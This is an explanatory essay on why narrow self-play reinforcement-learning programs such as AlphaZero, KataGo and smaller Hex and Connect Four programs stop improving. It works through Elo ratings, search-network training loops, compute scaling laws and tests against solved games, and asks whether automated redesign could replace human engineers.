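# Why narrow reinforcement-learning systems stop improving, and whether they can improve without human engineers

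## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that records how well things went, and shifts towards the actions that led to more reward. Programs trained this way play chess and Go better than any person. A common claim about them is that a program learning a single task improves quickly, then stops improving until human engineers redesign it.

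The claim joins three statements:

1. A system with a fixed design levels off.
2. Only a change of design restarts its progress.
3. People have to make that change.

The claim that a system stops improving and the claim that it needs human engineers to improve again each need their own evidence. A system that levels off might improve again with only more computing power, or it might need a redesign that another program could supply.

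AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of the state of AI, made a version of the claim when it classed reinforcement learning as "narrow AI", a category it associated with heavy human engineering and with programs that do not easily generalise beyond one task. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that Go programs had stayed at strong amateur level for years before AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016. That history supports the claim less than it seems to, because the whole field had stalled while researchers kept working on Go programs. Human redesign did not guarantee progress either.

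The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that the creative exploration of ideas in AI is "mostly going on in the minds of the great AI researchers".

### Learning noughts and crosses from matchboxes

One very small learning machine illustrates most of the terms. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes MENACE, a stack of matchboxes that learned noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). It had one box for each of the 287 essentially different positions the opening player can face. Each box held beads, with one colour for each available move. To choose a move, the operator shook and tilted the box for the current position, then played the move matching the colour of the first bead to reach the front.

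The box for the empty board held four beads in each of three colours, which stood for a corner, a side and the centre, so MENACE opened in a corner one time in three. A rule that gives every possible action a probability in every situation is called a *policy*, and MENACE's policy consisted of the beads in its boxes.

After each game, the operator applied the reward by changing the beads in every box used. A win added three beads of the colour played, a draw added one, and a defeat removed the bead played. If MENACE opened in a corner and won, the opening box then held seven corner beads out of fifteen, and the chance of a corner opening rose from 33% to 47%. If it lost, the box held three corner beads out of eleven, and the chance fell to 27%. Boxes for later moves started with fewer beads, so a single result changed their probabilities more. This makes sense because the last moves of a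 lost game are the most likely to have caused the loss.

MENACE had no *value estimate*, a number for each position that predicts how the game will end. A different learner for the same game could keep a table of them, with 1 for a won position, 0 for a lost one and 0.5 for everything undecided. After each move it nudges the earlier position's number towards the later one's:

new value = old value + α × (value of next position − old value)

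Here α is a small fraction that sets how fast the program learns. With α at 0.1, a position's value rises from 0.5 to 0.54 when it leads to a position worth 0.9. Over many games, the final results gradually change the values of earlier positions in the table, so the program can judge a move long before the game ends. Chess and Go have far too many positions for a table or a wall of matchboxes. Programs for those games instead use a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in a position and outputs move probabilities and an estimate of the position's value.

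The learner also needs games to learn from. Michie had a program written for a Pegasus 2 computer that played both sides at about a game a second. When one side learned against an opponent that moved at random, it did not reach infallible play in either of two runs. When both sides learned, they reached near-expert play within a few hundred games. This second arrangement is called *self-play* because the system generates its own experience by playing copies of itself. It is appealing because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. "You can never rest, you must always improve," Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine. But whether the learner can keep improving also depends on the rest of the design, and in noughts and crosses two near-expert players can do little except draw.

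Michie's fallible runs are a small example of the whole claim. He blamed reinforcement that was too strong, so that the program "jumped to premature conclusions". The Pegasus program stored its policy as odds and multiplied them after each game. In Michie's illustration, a multiplier of 2 turns odds of 2 to 3 into 4 to 3, which raises a move's probability from 40% to 57% after one win, and bad moves often win against a random opponent. Michie then changed the program so that it scored each result against the average of past results, which meant that a draw after a string of defeats would count as a success.

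The program stopped improving under a fixed design, and a person diagnosed the problem and changed the design. The 1963 paper has no results for the altered program, so the diagnosis remained a good guess. The episode also doesn't show that the change needed a person, because a second program that tried reinforcement strengths one after another might have found a better one.

### What engineers supply before training starts

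AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is the usual example of a system that taught itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues started it from random play and gave it no knowledge of the games beyond their rules, but they still had to make many decisions themselves.

| Item | What the engineers chose for AlphaZero |
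|---|---|
| Task and rules | Chess, shogi or Go, with perfect knowledge of the rules |
| Reward | −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win |
| Network | A deep network whose inputs and outputs match the grid of the board |
| Learning algorithm | A search through possible continuations finds better move probabilities; training pulls the network towards them and towards the actual results |
| Settings | 800 simulated continuations per move; a learning rate of 0.2, cut three times during the run; random noise scaled to the usual number of legal moves |
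| Source of experience | Self-play by the latest version of the network, 44 million games in the case of chess |
| Compute | 5,000 specialised processors to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network |
| Stopping rule | 700,000 training steps, about nine hours for chess |

Once these choices are in place, training runs by itself. The program plays, scores the result, adjusts its weights and plays again. In this *inner loop*, the weights change and the design stays fixed. In the *outer loop*, someone or something changes the design by altering the network, the algorithm, a setting or the source of experience, then runs the inner loop again and compares the results. Michie carried out the outer loop for the noughts-and-crosses program.

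The outer loop need not be run by a person. Even for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor at Go, an automatic procedure tuned the search settings. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) goes much further and describes an agent that edits the code for training a language model, runs the experiment and tries again. The agent's score is the number of bits the model needs per byte of unseen text, so lower is better. It reached 2.681 overnight after 101 experiments and 2.608 after a week and 2,147 experiments. The second night's 104 experiments lowered the score by 0.020, while the final 1,529 lowered it by 0.026, so progress in an outer loop can start to slow too. People had also fixed the dataset, the vocabulary and the data pipeline in advance, and *AutoResearch-RL* suggests that a more powerful agent would change the last two as well.

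"Without human engineering" therefore means little until one says which items people have handed over. AlphaZero learned without human games or the handcrafted evaluation of positions used in older chess programs. AutoResearch-RL's agent took over the training code. In both cases people still chose the task and defined success, which may be the hardest items to hand over. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that skill in crafting the objective is part of what separates a great machine-learning researcher from an average one. The objective in a game is simply to win, while the objective for a self-driving car has to balance speed, the law and human life.

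The word "self-improvement" is ambiguous in the same way. An article in Scientific American discusses AlphaGo Zero's self-play alongside Good's idea of a machine intelligent enough to rewrite itself, with each version better than the last at producing the next. AlphaGo Zero improved its weights through the inner loop, whereas Good's machine would have to run the outer loop on itself and get better at running it. Good's process is called *recursive self-improvement*, and strong self-play alone is not evidence of it.

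### Why a curve goes flat

A *plateau* is a stretch of training in which more compute or experience brings little or no measured gain. Plateaus that look identical on a graph can have different causes.

Sometimes a system stops improving because it has reached a *task limit*, meaning that no better performance is possible. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs on Hex, a game in which two players race to connect their own sides of a board, using boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Every run followed an S-shaped curve from random play up to a plateau, and the best programs matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly at these sizes. Neither people nor machines could improve on that result by redesigning the programs.

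A *design limit* is a plateau that the system would get past with a different network, algorithm, setting or source of experience. Michie's over-strong reinforcement probably caused one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models and notes that many level off early, or get worse with more compute because training becomes unstable. Some design choices made training more stable at high compute. This is decent evidence for the redesign part of the claim, at least for those algorithms.

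The two limits are harder to tell apart in practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, separates a "stalled" run from a "saturated" one. This kind of training compares a group of answers to the same question. In a stalled run, the groups become unanimous early, so no answer scores better than another and the program has nothing to learn from. In a saturated run, the answers still vary, but their average score is close to a ceiling. The guide advises leaving a saturated run alone, since new settings will mostly add noise. Although tuning cannot raise this ceiling, it is a design limit rather than a task limit, because it is set by the success that the original model could already produce, and a better original model might score higher on the same task.

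Finally, a *measurement limit* is a plateau, or an apparent gain, that comes from the way people score performance. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports a case of this, although the training used worked examples rather than reinforcement learning. Raising one training setting from 12K to 16K moved the total number of successes from 111 to 110, which looks like a plateau. But of the 34 tasks that at least one of the models solved, the 16K model did better on 11 and worse on 13. The total correctly showed that overall reliability had not risen, but it didn't show how much the system had changed.

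### Reading an Elo rating

In two-player games the usual score is the Elo rating, and it has quirks that matter for any argument about plateaus. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1/(1+10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players have *d* = 0 and expect 0.5 each.

| Rating gap *d* | 10^(−d/400) | Expected score | Points from 100 games |
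|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.562 | 1/1.562 = 0.640 | 64 |
| 200 | 0.316 | 1/1.316 = 0.760 | 76 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 1/1.100 = 0.909 | 91 |

Chess officials use a printed table that differs slightly from the formula. The table from FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, lists 0.64, 0.76 and 0.92 for the same gaps. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* calls the formula a close approximation.

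The Elo formula depends only on a player's total points, so different mixes of wins and draws can produce the same rating gap. In its 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That makes 64 points, which corresponds to a gap of about 100 Elo. A player who won 64 games and lost 36 would have the same gap. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in high-level chess compared with shogi or Go, and that perfect chess is commonly believed to end in a draw. If so, a chess program's Elo curve may flatten partly because the program has little room left to improve and partly because the compressed scale makes its remaining gains look smaller.

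Elo ratings are also relative. Adding 500 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction, so a rating is meaningful only within the pool of players that produced it. Jones avoided this by fixing perfect play at zero, which is possible only where a perfect player exists. The system also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings carry no information about who will win.

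### More compute or a new design

One part of the claim is that only redesign restarts progress, and testing it requires a definition of "redesign". Suppose a run flattens and the engineers let it continue for ten times as long, or give it ten times as many processors. This takes the inner loop further without changing the design, so it is not redesign. If progress resumes, this part of the claim is false for that system. The distinction matters because published curves often end where somebody chose to stop training. Silver and colleagues ended AlphaZero's training at 700,000 steps and mention that AlphaGo Zero eventually trained for 100 times as long.

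Redesign includes a new architecture (a different arrangement of the network), a new learning algorithm, and any new setting or source of experience introduced in response to the plateau. Cuts to the learning rate, such as the three in AlphaZero's training, are part of the fixed design if engineers schedule them in advance, but part of the outer loop if an engineer makes them by hand after seeing performance level off.

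A larger network of the same kind is a borderline case. Jones treated the depth of the network, its width and the length of the run as three ways of using compute, and described the best results with a single family of curves. On that view, a larger network is just more compute. But someone has to choose the size, and the size limits what the network can represent. Jones's networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024. Two layers of 512 were enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board, but a single neuron should not be expected to reach it however long it trains. It is sensible to report gains from a larger network separately, without treating them as proof that the old design could keep improving or that it needed new ideas.

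Changing the rules or the reward creates a new task, so improvement afterwards cannot show that the system has passed its plateau on the old one.

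## How self-play raises playing strength, and how the gains shrink

AlphaZero improves because its network plays better with a search than without one, and training brings the network's choices closer to the search's. The next search then starts from a better network and can find better moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced this cycle for AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero uses nearly the same one.

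### One turn of the cycle

In an example with made-up numbers, a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and predicts a final result of 0.2, on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win).

The program then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time. Each of its 800 simulations starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the result into its record of every move along the path. At each step it follows the move with the highest total of

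average value so far + k × network probability × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

where k is a constant. The second part is a bonus for moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried. Suppose that k is 1 and that A has had 80 of the first 100 visits, B 15 and C 5. The bonus is 0.07 for A and 0.19 for B, so B overtakes A unless A's average value is at least 0.11 higher. A move that the network underrated still gets some visits this way, and it gets many more if the positions after it turn out well.

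Say the 800 simulations end up as 200 visits to A, 560 to B and 40 to C. The program picks its move at random in those proportions, then searches again at the next position, and so on until the game ends. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The network's weights | |
| p | The network's move probabilities | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
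| v | The network's predicted result | 0.2 |
| π | Each move's share of the search visits | 0.25, 0.70, 0.05 |
| z | The actual result for the player to move | +1, a win |
| (z − v)² | Error in the predicted result | 0.64 |
| −π·log p | Mismatch between search and network: each share in π times the logarithm of the matching probability in p, added up, with the sign reversed | 1.09 |
| c‖θ‖² | A small constant c times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages the network from fitting a few games too closely | |

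The mismatch term would still be 0.75 if the network copied π exactly, because the search spread its visits over three moves. The remaining 0.34 measures the gap between network and search. The network gives each move a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training pushes each raw score in proportion to π − p, which is +0.40 for B, −0.35 for A and −0.05 for C.

After many such updates, the program plays new games with the new weights. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that the search makes these games slightly better than those already in the training data. Human games do not improve in this way. Silver and colleagues trained a second copy of AlphaGo Zero's network to predict the moves of human experts. This copy played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

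### Why the gap narrows

Suppose the network learns to give A 25%, B 70% and C 5%, and a new search of the same size splits its visits the same way. Then π − p is zero, and the search provides no further training signal about which move to choose here. The simplest explanation of why the cycle slows is that this signal, the gap between network and search, shrinks as the network learns what the search can find.

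The search improves along with the network. If it always stayed 200 Elo ahead and the network always caught up at the same pace, the rating would climb in a straight line. For the gains to shrink, either the search's lead must shrink or the network must catch up more slowly.

The search's lead over the network shrinks in positions where the network already picks the best move, and in positions where a better move exists but 800 simulations are too few to find it. The network may also be too small to fit the search results for millions of positions at once, so that correcting its play in one position makes its play worse in another. In that case, playing strength levels off even though the search still finds better moves than the network does.

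AlphaGo Zero's final ratings suggest that the gap between the network and its search does persist. After 40 days of training, the full program was rated 5,185, and its network playing without search was rated 3,055. With a difference of 2,130 Elo, the bare network would be expected to win about one game in 200,000. Part of the difference comes from the test conditions, since the full program had 5 seconds per move in the rating tournament and about 0.4 seconds in self-play. Small differences in move probabilities can also add up over a long game, but the network was still far from matching its own search.

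A deeper search can also reopen a gap that has closed. With 8,000 simulations instead of 800, the search might find that C was winning. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program, trained in 2.5 days on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), that has a rating of 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The paper lists deeper search during self-play as something still to test. Each training game would take more computation, so the program would learn from better examples but fewer of them. The shrinking gap explains why a run with a fixed search slows down, but not how far the same network could improve with a stronger search.

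The other half of the loss trains the value estimate, which is the network's prediction of the game's result. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) notes that the search supplies a target for the policy at every move, while the target for the value arrives only when the game ends. A game of 80 moves therefore yields 80 policy targets but only one independent outcome. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) argues that having so few outcomes can slow learning of the value estimate and therefore of the policy, because the search improves on the network only if its value estimates are accurate enough.

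The loss is a poor guide to whether learning has stopped. In an evenly balanced position the correct prediction is 0, but every decisive game gives an error of 1. The errors stay large even when the network has nothing left to learn about that position, because the changes that wins and losses make to the prediction cancel out.

### The training curves

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random play.

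| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20 blocks of layers | 40 blocks of layers |
| Training time | About 3 days | About 40 days |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Weight updates | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Strength | Passed AlphaGo Lee (rated 3,739) after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 after 72 | Elo 5,185; beat AlphaGo Master (rated 4,858) 89–11 |

AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The smaller network won its match 100–0, which is consistent with any sufficiently large rating gap, so the result doesn't determine its final rating. The larger network's match is a good check on its rating, because a lead of 327 Elo predicts 87 points from 100 games and it scored 89.

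The second run gained a lot, but it differed from the first in more than training time. Its network was twice as deep, and an automatic procedure had retuned the search settings using the network from the first run. If the searches were the same size, the second run also used roughly twelve times as much computation on self-play, with about six times as many games and twice the work per position. We can't tell from this comparison how much each change contributed, but it does show that the algorithm could improve on its 3-day result.

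The learning-rate schedule may also have helped flatten the curves. The rate started at 0.01, then fell to 0.001 after 400,000 updates and to 0.0001 after 600,000. The larger network spent about four-fifths of its training at a hundredth of the original rate. A lower rate usually helps a network settle, but it limits how far new experience can move the weights.

In the AlphaZero runs, playing strength rose just as steeply at the start. AlphaZero passed Stockfish in chess after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. It passed Elmo, a champion program, in shogi after 110,000 steps and AlphaGo Lee in Go after 165,000. The later gains were much smaller than the climb from random play. In the final matches reported by Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero's score against Stockfish corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo. Against Elmo it won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8, which corresponds to a lead of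 about 400 Elo. These leads may overstate what the later training added, because players had a minute per move in the matches but only a second in the tests during training, and AlphaZero gained more from the extra time than its opponents did.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, note that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both improved very little late in training. They suggest that the networks may have been too small for the amount of computing power DeepMind used. Testing this requires many training runs with networks of different sizes, which is feasible only in simpler games.

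### What a tenfold increase in compute buys

Jones did this with his Hex programs. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them with about 700 million games. He then took the best rating that any program had reached for each amount of training compute. These best results form what Jones calls the compute frontier, and on the sloping part they fit a simple formula:

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(compute) − 430 × board width − 4,400

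Compute here is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The formula applies between random play and perfect play, which is rated zero. It gives these values for the 9×9 board.

| Training compute (operations) | Best rating on the 9×9 board |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | −1,640 |
| 10¹⁴ | −1,130 |
| 10¹⁵ | −620 |
| 10¹⁶ | −110 |
| 10¹⁷ | 0, perfect play |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one before and adds about 500 Elo, until play is perfect. Making the board one cell wider multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 takes six such steps, so perfect play needs about 118,000 times as much compute. The frontiers for small boards also predicted those for larger boards well, and Jones found no sudden jumps that might have marked a key insight.

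Doubling the compute brings 500 × log₁₀ 2, or about 150 Elo. The expected score against the program with half the compute is then

1/(1 + 10^(−150/400)) = 1/1.42 = 0.70

or 70 points from 100 games. Jones gives the figure as two-thirds and compares it to a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two-thirds of the time. It's a nice picture of a program collecting strategies, but it would mean 400 Elo per tenfold increase, and the fitted slope is steeper. When Jones rated every program against a single strong opponent, the slope came out steeper still, at 600. Jones himself allowed that the match might be luck.

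Under this formula, a program that stays on the frontier as it trains, using the same compute every day, would gain 150 Elo on the second day, 88 on the third and only 23 on the tenth. Its rating would appear to level off when plotted against days, but would form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of total compute. A curve that flattens against hours or training steps may therefore reflect a constant gain for each doubling of total compute rather than a limit on playing strength.

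Compute can also be used for search during play. The ratings above all come from programs that searched 64 positions per move. When Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions, he found that a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play at the same strength. This trade-off holds until the search is down to a single position. Jones suggests that the two kinds of compute trade off so evenly because search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare for every position that might arise. As the search grew, each snapshot's rating followed its own S-shaped curve and eventually levelled off.

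### A larger network for every budget

Neumann and Gros studied the same questions in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each turn and try to line up five pieces. They trained AlphaZero programs with layers 4 to 256 neurons wide and repeated each training run six times with different random starts.

The researchers trained every network enough for its size to become the limiting factor. In both games, final playing strength then rose by about 350 Elo for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. The trend broke only near perfect play, which they checked in Connect Four with a program that solves the game. A small network therefore stopped improving at a level that a larger network of the same design could pass.

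They next looked for the best result at each level of compute, as Jones had. An Elo rating is a logarithm, so a rating that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute means that the underlying strength grows as a power of compute. If program *i* has compute *Cᵢ* and program *j* has *Cⱼ*, then

expected score of *i* = 1/(1 + (*Cⱼ*/*Cᵢ*)^α)

The exponent α is the number of Elo points per tenfold increase divided by 400.

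| Game | α for compute | Elo per tenfold compute | Score against half the compute | Compute needed for 1,000 Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.25 | 500 | 70% | 100 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% | About 35,000 times |

The scaling law has the same form across the games, but the amount of compute needed differs. Jones's two-thirds rule also fails for the two new games. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex needs so much less compute. They suggest that the cause may lie in the games or in the networks, since Jones increased depth as well as width.

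These exponents also give the best network size for a given compute budget. In Connect Four, playing strength grows as network size to the power 0.88 and as compute to the power 0.55, so the best size grows as compute to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is about 4.2 times as large. Training a network to convergence wastes compute, because a larger network stopped earlier would play better after the same amount. If the rule carried over to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, networks up to a hundred times larger would have played better after the same training compute. But this extrapolates a long way, from small networks on small boards to a different kind of network on much larger boards. A smaller network can also search more positions in the same time during a game.

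### One run and the frontier

In the same experiments, a single run with a fixed network levels off, while the best result across many networks keeps rising as the budget grows. When one Connect Four network stops improving, a larger network with the same algorithm, rules and reward would continue to improve, so the plateau doesn't show that self-play has reached its limit.

Steady gains in rating require exponentially more compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that chess engines might keep improving in this way for many orders of magnitude of compute, although they can already beat any human. The pattern also extends beyond two-player games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) rates programs on single-player tasks by treating their separate scores as match results, and again fits the best rating with a straight line in the logarithm of compute.

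The rule for choosing the larger network is a line of arithmetic that a program could apply, which weakens the claim that only new ideas from engineers can restart progress. But applying the rule does not guarantee improvement. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a larger network that replaced a smaller one recovered its predecessor's strength but did not surpass it in the time available. Neumann and Gros, in *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2022), warned that the trend will break for large networks if nobody adjusts the training settings to suit them.

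### Common positions first

The gains may shrink so regularly because of how often each position comes up. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted the positions in their programs' games and ranked them from most to least common. The counts roughly followed Zipf's law, a pattern known from word frequencies, in which the hundredth most common item appears about a hundredth as often as the first. Most of the pattern arises because all games share the same start and then branch into more and more positions, and even random play produces something similar.

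The networks predicted results best in the most common positions and worse in rarer ones, even though the common early positions are harder for a conventional solver, which has more continuations to examine. Larger networks did better than smaller ones.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a network ten times as large can master ten times as many positions. Under Zipf's law, positions ranked 11 to 100 by frequency together come up about as often as those ranked 101 to 1,000. Each tenfold increase in size would then add a roughly equal share of the positions met in play, and so a steady gain in strength. This is only an intuition, since Neumann and Gros stress that nobody has a full theory connecting the frequencies to Elo, but they do have some experimental support for a connection. When they changed how randomly trained programs chose their moves, the distribution of positions and the gain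 from network size changed together, even in a range where the quality of the moves stayed the same.

The trend did not hold in two other games, checkers and Oware (in which players capture seeds from pits). Larger networks played better up to a certain size and worse beyond it. Oware programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the obstacle was a design limit, as defined here, rather than perfect play.

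Neumann and Gros trace the failure to the ends of games. In both Oware and checkers, players capture pieces until the board is nearly empty, so many games pass through the same few late positions, which become unusually common in the training data. In Oware, the larger networks predicted results better in these late positions but worse in the openings, where good judgement matters more. During training, the largest network learned the openings and then partly lost what it had learned. One possible reason is that the value of an opening position keeps changing as the players improve, while the value of a nearly finished game hardly changes. The evidence is weaker for checkers, where the shift to late positions is more gradual. Deleting late positions from the Oware data would not be enough, they caution, because these positions overlap only partly with whatever the networks are overfitting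 to.

In their 2022 study of scaling laws, Neumann and Gros had suspected a more mundane cause, the format of the network's input. The network received Oware's board as counts of seeds, but the boards of Connect Four and Pentago as zeros and ones. They had seen large networks fail in the same way on a toy problem with inputs like Oware's, and had fixed that failure with a safeguard that AlphaGo Zero used and AlphaZero dropped. It let a new network generate training games only after it had beaten the current best one in a test match.

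## Telling a limit of the game from a limit of the program

A flat learning curve looks the same whether a program plays perfectly, needs a different design, or faces opponents too weak to expose its remaining mistakes. Finding the cause takes evidence from outside the training run, such as the stronger Oware programs that Neumann and Gros produced with other settings.

| Test | What it can show | Where it falls short |
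|---|---|---|
| Check the program's moves against a solved game | Whether it still makes mistakes | People have solved only small games and special positions |
| Play a match with a handicap | Roughly how many points or stones separate two players | The distance to an opponent is not the distance to perfect play |
| Count draws between top programs | Whether little is left to gain, if perfect play ends in a draw | Two programs can miss the same wins |
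| Find a later program that beats the flat one | That the flat one had not reached a task limit | Failure to find one proves little |

If the later program wins in the last test, that proves the earlier one had not reached the limit of the game, because nobody can beat a perfect player over a match in which the sides take turns going first. This is true even if the later program wins only by exploiting a blind spot and is no better overall. But the win doesn't show whether the improvement needed a new design or only more compute.

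### Programs checked against perfect play

Romein and Bal solved Awari (another name for Oware) in 2002, producing a database of perfect play that they used to check two top programs, Marvin and Softwari. People had assumed that both were almost perfect. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that they had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. At 87%, a program that makes 30 moves in a game gets about four of them wrong. Some of those mistakes may have cost a seed or two without changing the winner, but the programs had room to improve.

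Nobody has solved Go on the full board, so Husna and Müller, at the University of Alberta, tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on endgame puzzles that can be solved exactly. In these puzzles, safe stones divide the board into separate small battles, and an exact solver can analyse each battle and combine the results. In the 22 original puzzles, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They tested a weak and a strong KataGo network, each alone and with a search of 100 simulations.

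| Positions | Weak network alone | Strong network alone | Weak with search | Strong with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 puzzles, adapted for the solver | 36% | 62% | 41% | 77% |
| 126 positions from perfect play of nine puzzles | 78% | 94% | 84% | 98% |
| 371 simplified versions of one puzzle | 96% | 99.6% | 97% | 99.7% |

The percentages are the share of moves that were correct. Positions in the easier sets often have four to ten winning moves, while the 22 puzzles have only one or two each. KataGo also played full games against the solver from the 126 positions, using 500 simulations per move, and kept its win 90.8% of the time.

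The researchers then doubled the search ten times, to 102,400 simulations. The weak network kept improving on the hard puzzles but reached only about 60%. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. In one puzzle with a single winning move, nearly all the simulations after the first 25,600 went to a losing move. Performance therefore levelled off, and even fell, while the solver could still find better moves. Husna and Müller trace many of the mistakes to long corridors of territory with similar values, which the network had not learned to rank correctly.

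These puzzles come from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames and are unusually hard. The error rates show that KataGo doesn't play perfectly, but we can't infer from them how much rating it could still gain, because few real games depend on such fine distinctions.

### Why drawn chess games hide differences

Chess programs also make mistakes in positions with known answers. Husna and Müller describe earlier tests of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, against databases of perfect endgame play. More training and deeper search both helped, but the program was still far from solving some endgames with only five pieces.

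An engine can make small mistakes in a game and still draw, and frequent draws narrow the rating gap between engines, as they did in AlphaZero's match with Stockfish. If engine A wins 40 games against engine B, draws 50 and loses 10, it scores 65% and leads by 108 Elo. If it wins 4, draws 95 and loses 1, it still wins four times as often as it loses, but it scores 51.5% and leads by only 10 Elo.

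Tournament organisers can restore the difference by starting games from openings that favour one side. Each pair of engines plays the opening twice, swapping colours, so neither gets an advantage. Suppose the opening favours White, and A wins 70% of its games as White while B wins 50% of its games as White, with the rest drawn. A averages 0.85 points with White and 0.25 with Black, or 55% overall, and its lead grows to 35 Elo. The opening must put White close to the boundary between a draw and a win. If White's advantage is too large, White wins both games and the engines tie again.

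A mix of wins and draws from one opening also proves that at least one engine has made a mistake, because perfect play from a given position always leads to the same result. But an engine that still has much to learn about lopsided openings may already be impossible to beat from the normal starting position. The special openings therefore measure real improvement, but at a broader task than winning ordinary games.

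### How many Elo points remain in Go

In 2020, members of a Go forum debated how far programs were from perfect play in the thread *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*. They included David Wu, the creator of KataGo, who posts as lightvector.

A program that sometimes scores against a perfect player is a finite Elo distance from it. Even one point in 10,000 games corresponds to a gap of about 1,600 Elo. Estimating the gap is harder without a perfect player to test against. A member called gennan noted that Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, had a self-play rating of 16,000, with random play at zero. If it was about 14 points on the board short of perfect play, gennan estimated, a perfect player would rate no higher than 21,600, allowing 400 Elo for each point. The estimate relies on Go scores coming in whole points, so a player close to perfection must lose by at least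 one point if it loses.

Wu objected that the same reasoning fails in chess. A chess result can change by only two steps, from a loss to a draw and from a draw to a win, so by that reasoning the range of skill should span no more than 800 Elo. Yet about 1,400 Elo separate a decent amateur from the best humans, and engines are rated far higher still. Another member, moha, replied that he had not meant to propose a general rule, and that chess results don't add up the way points in Go do. To gennan, the important thing was how often a player made mistakes that changed the result. A player who made one such mistake in every two games would score 25% against a perfect player and rate about 200 Elo lower.

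Wu's answer was that this count misses most of the skill. Losing a pawn may not change the theoretical result of a chess game, but it makes a losing mistake later more likely. In Go endgames, a poor choice can cost a quarter of a point, and four of them cost exactly one point. He illustrated this with four imaginary players who lose the following amounts per game through small mistakes:

| Player | Average loss in points | Typical variation |
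|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Suppose that the game starts almost exactly balanced and that the player who has lost fewer points by the end wins by half a point. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D, each more than 90% of the time. A 90% score corresponds to a gap of about 380 Elo, so the three gaps add up to more than 1,100 Elo. But A and D differ by only 0.35 points on the board, which under the proposed limit could account for at most 140 Elo.

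In reply, moha argued that a real game need not be balanced so finely, and that these players would have almost the same rating if they faced a wide variety of opponents. Wu countered that opponents near perfect play might all face the same delicate balance, because it would come from the game itself. He admitted that his model was oversimplified, and guessed that the range is finite and not absurdly large, but that the last few points could each be worth much more than 400 Elo.

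I find Wu's objection convincing as far as it goes: a small distance in points doesn't guarantee a small distance in Elo.

 The chess comparison is enough to defeat the 400-Elo limit, whether or not Go resembles his model.

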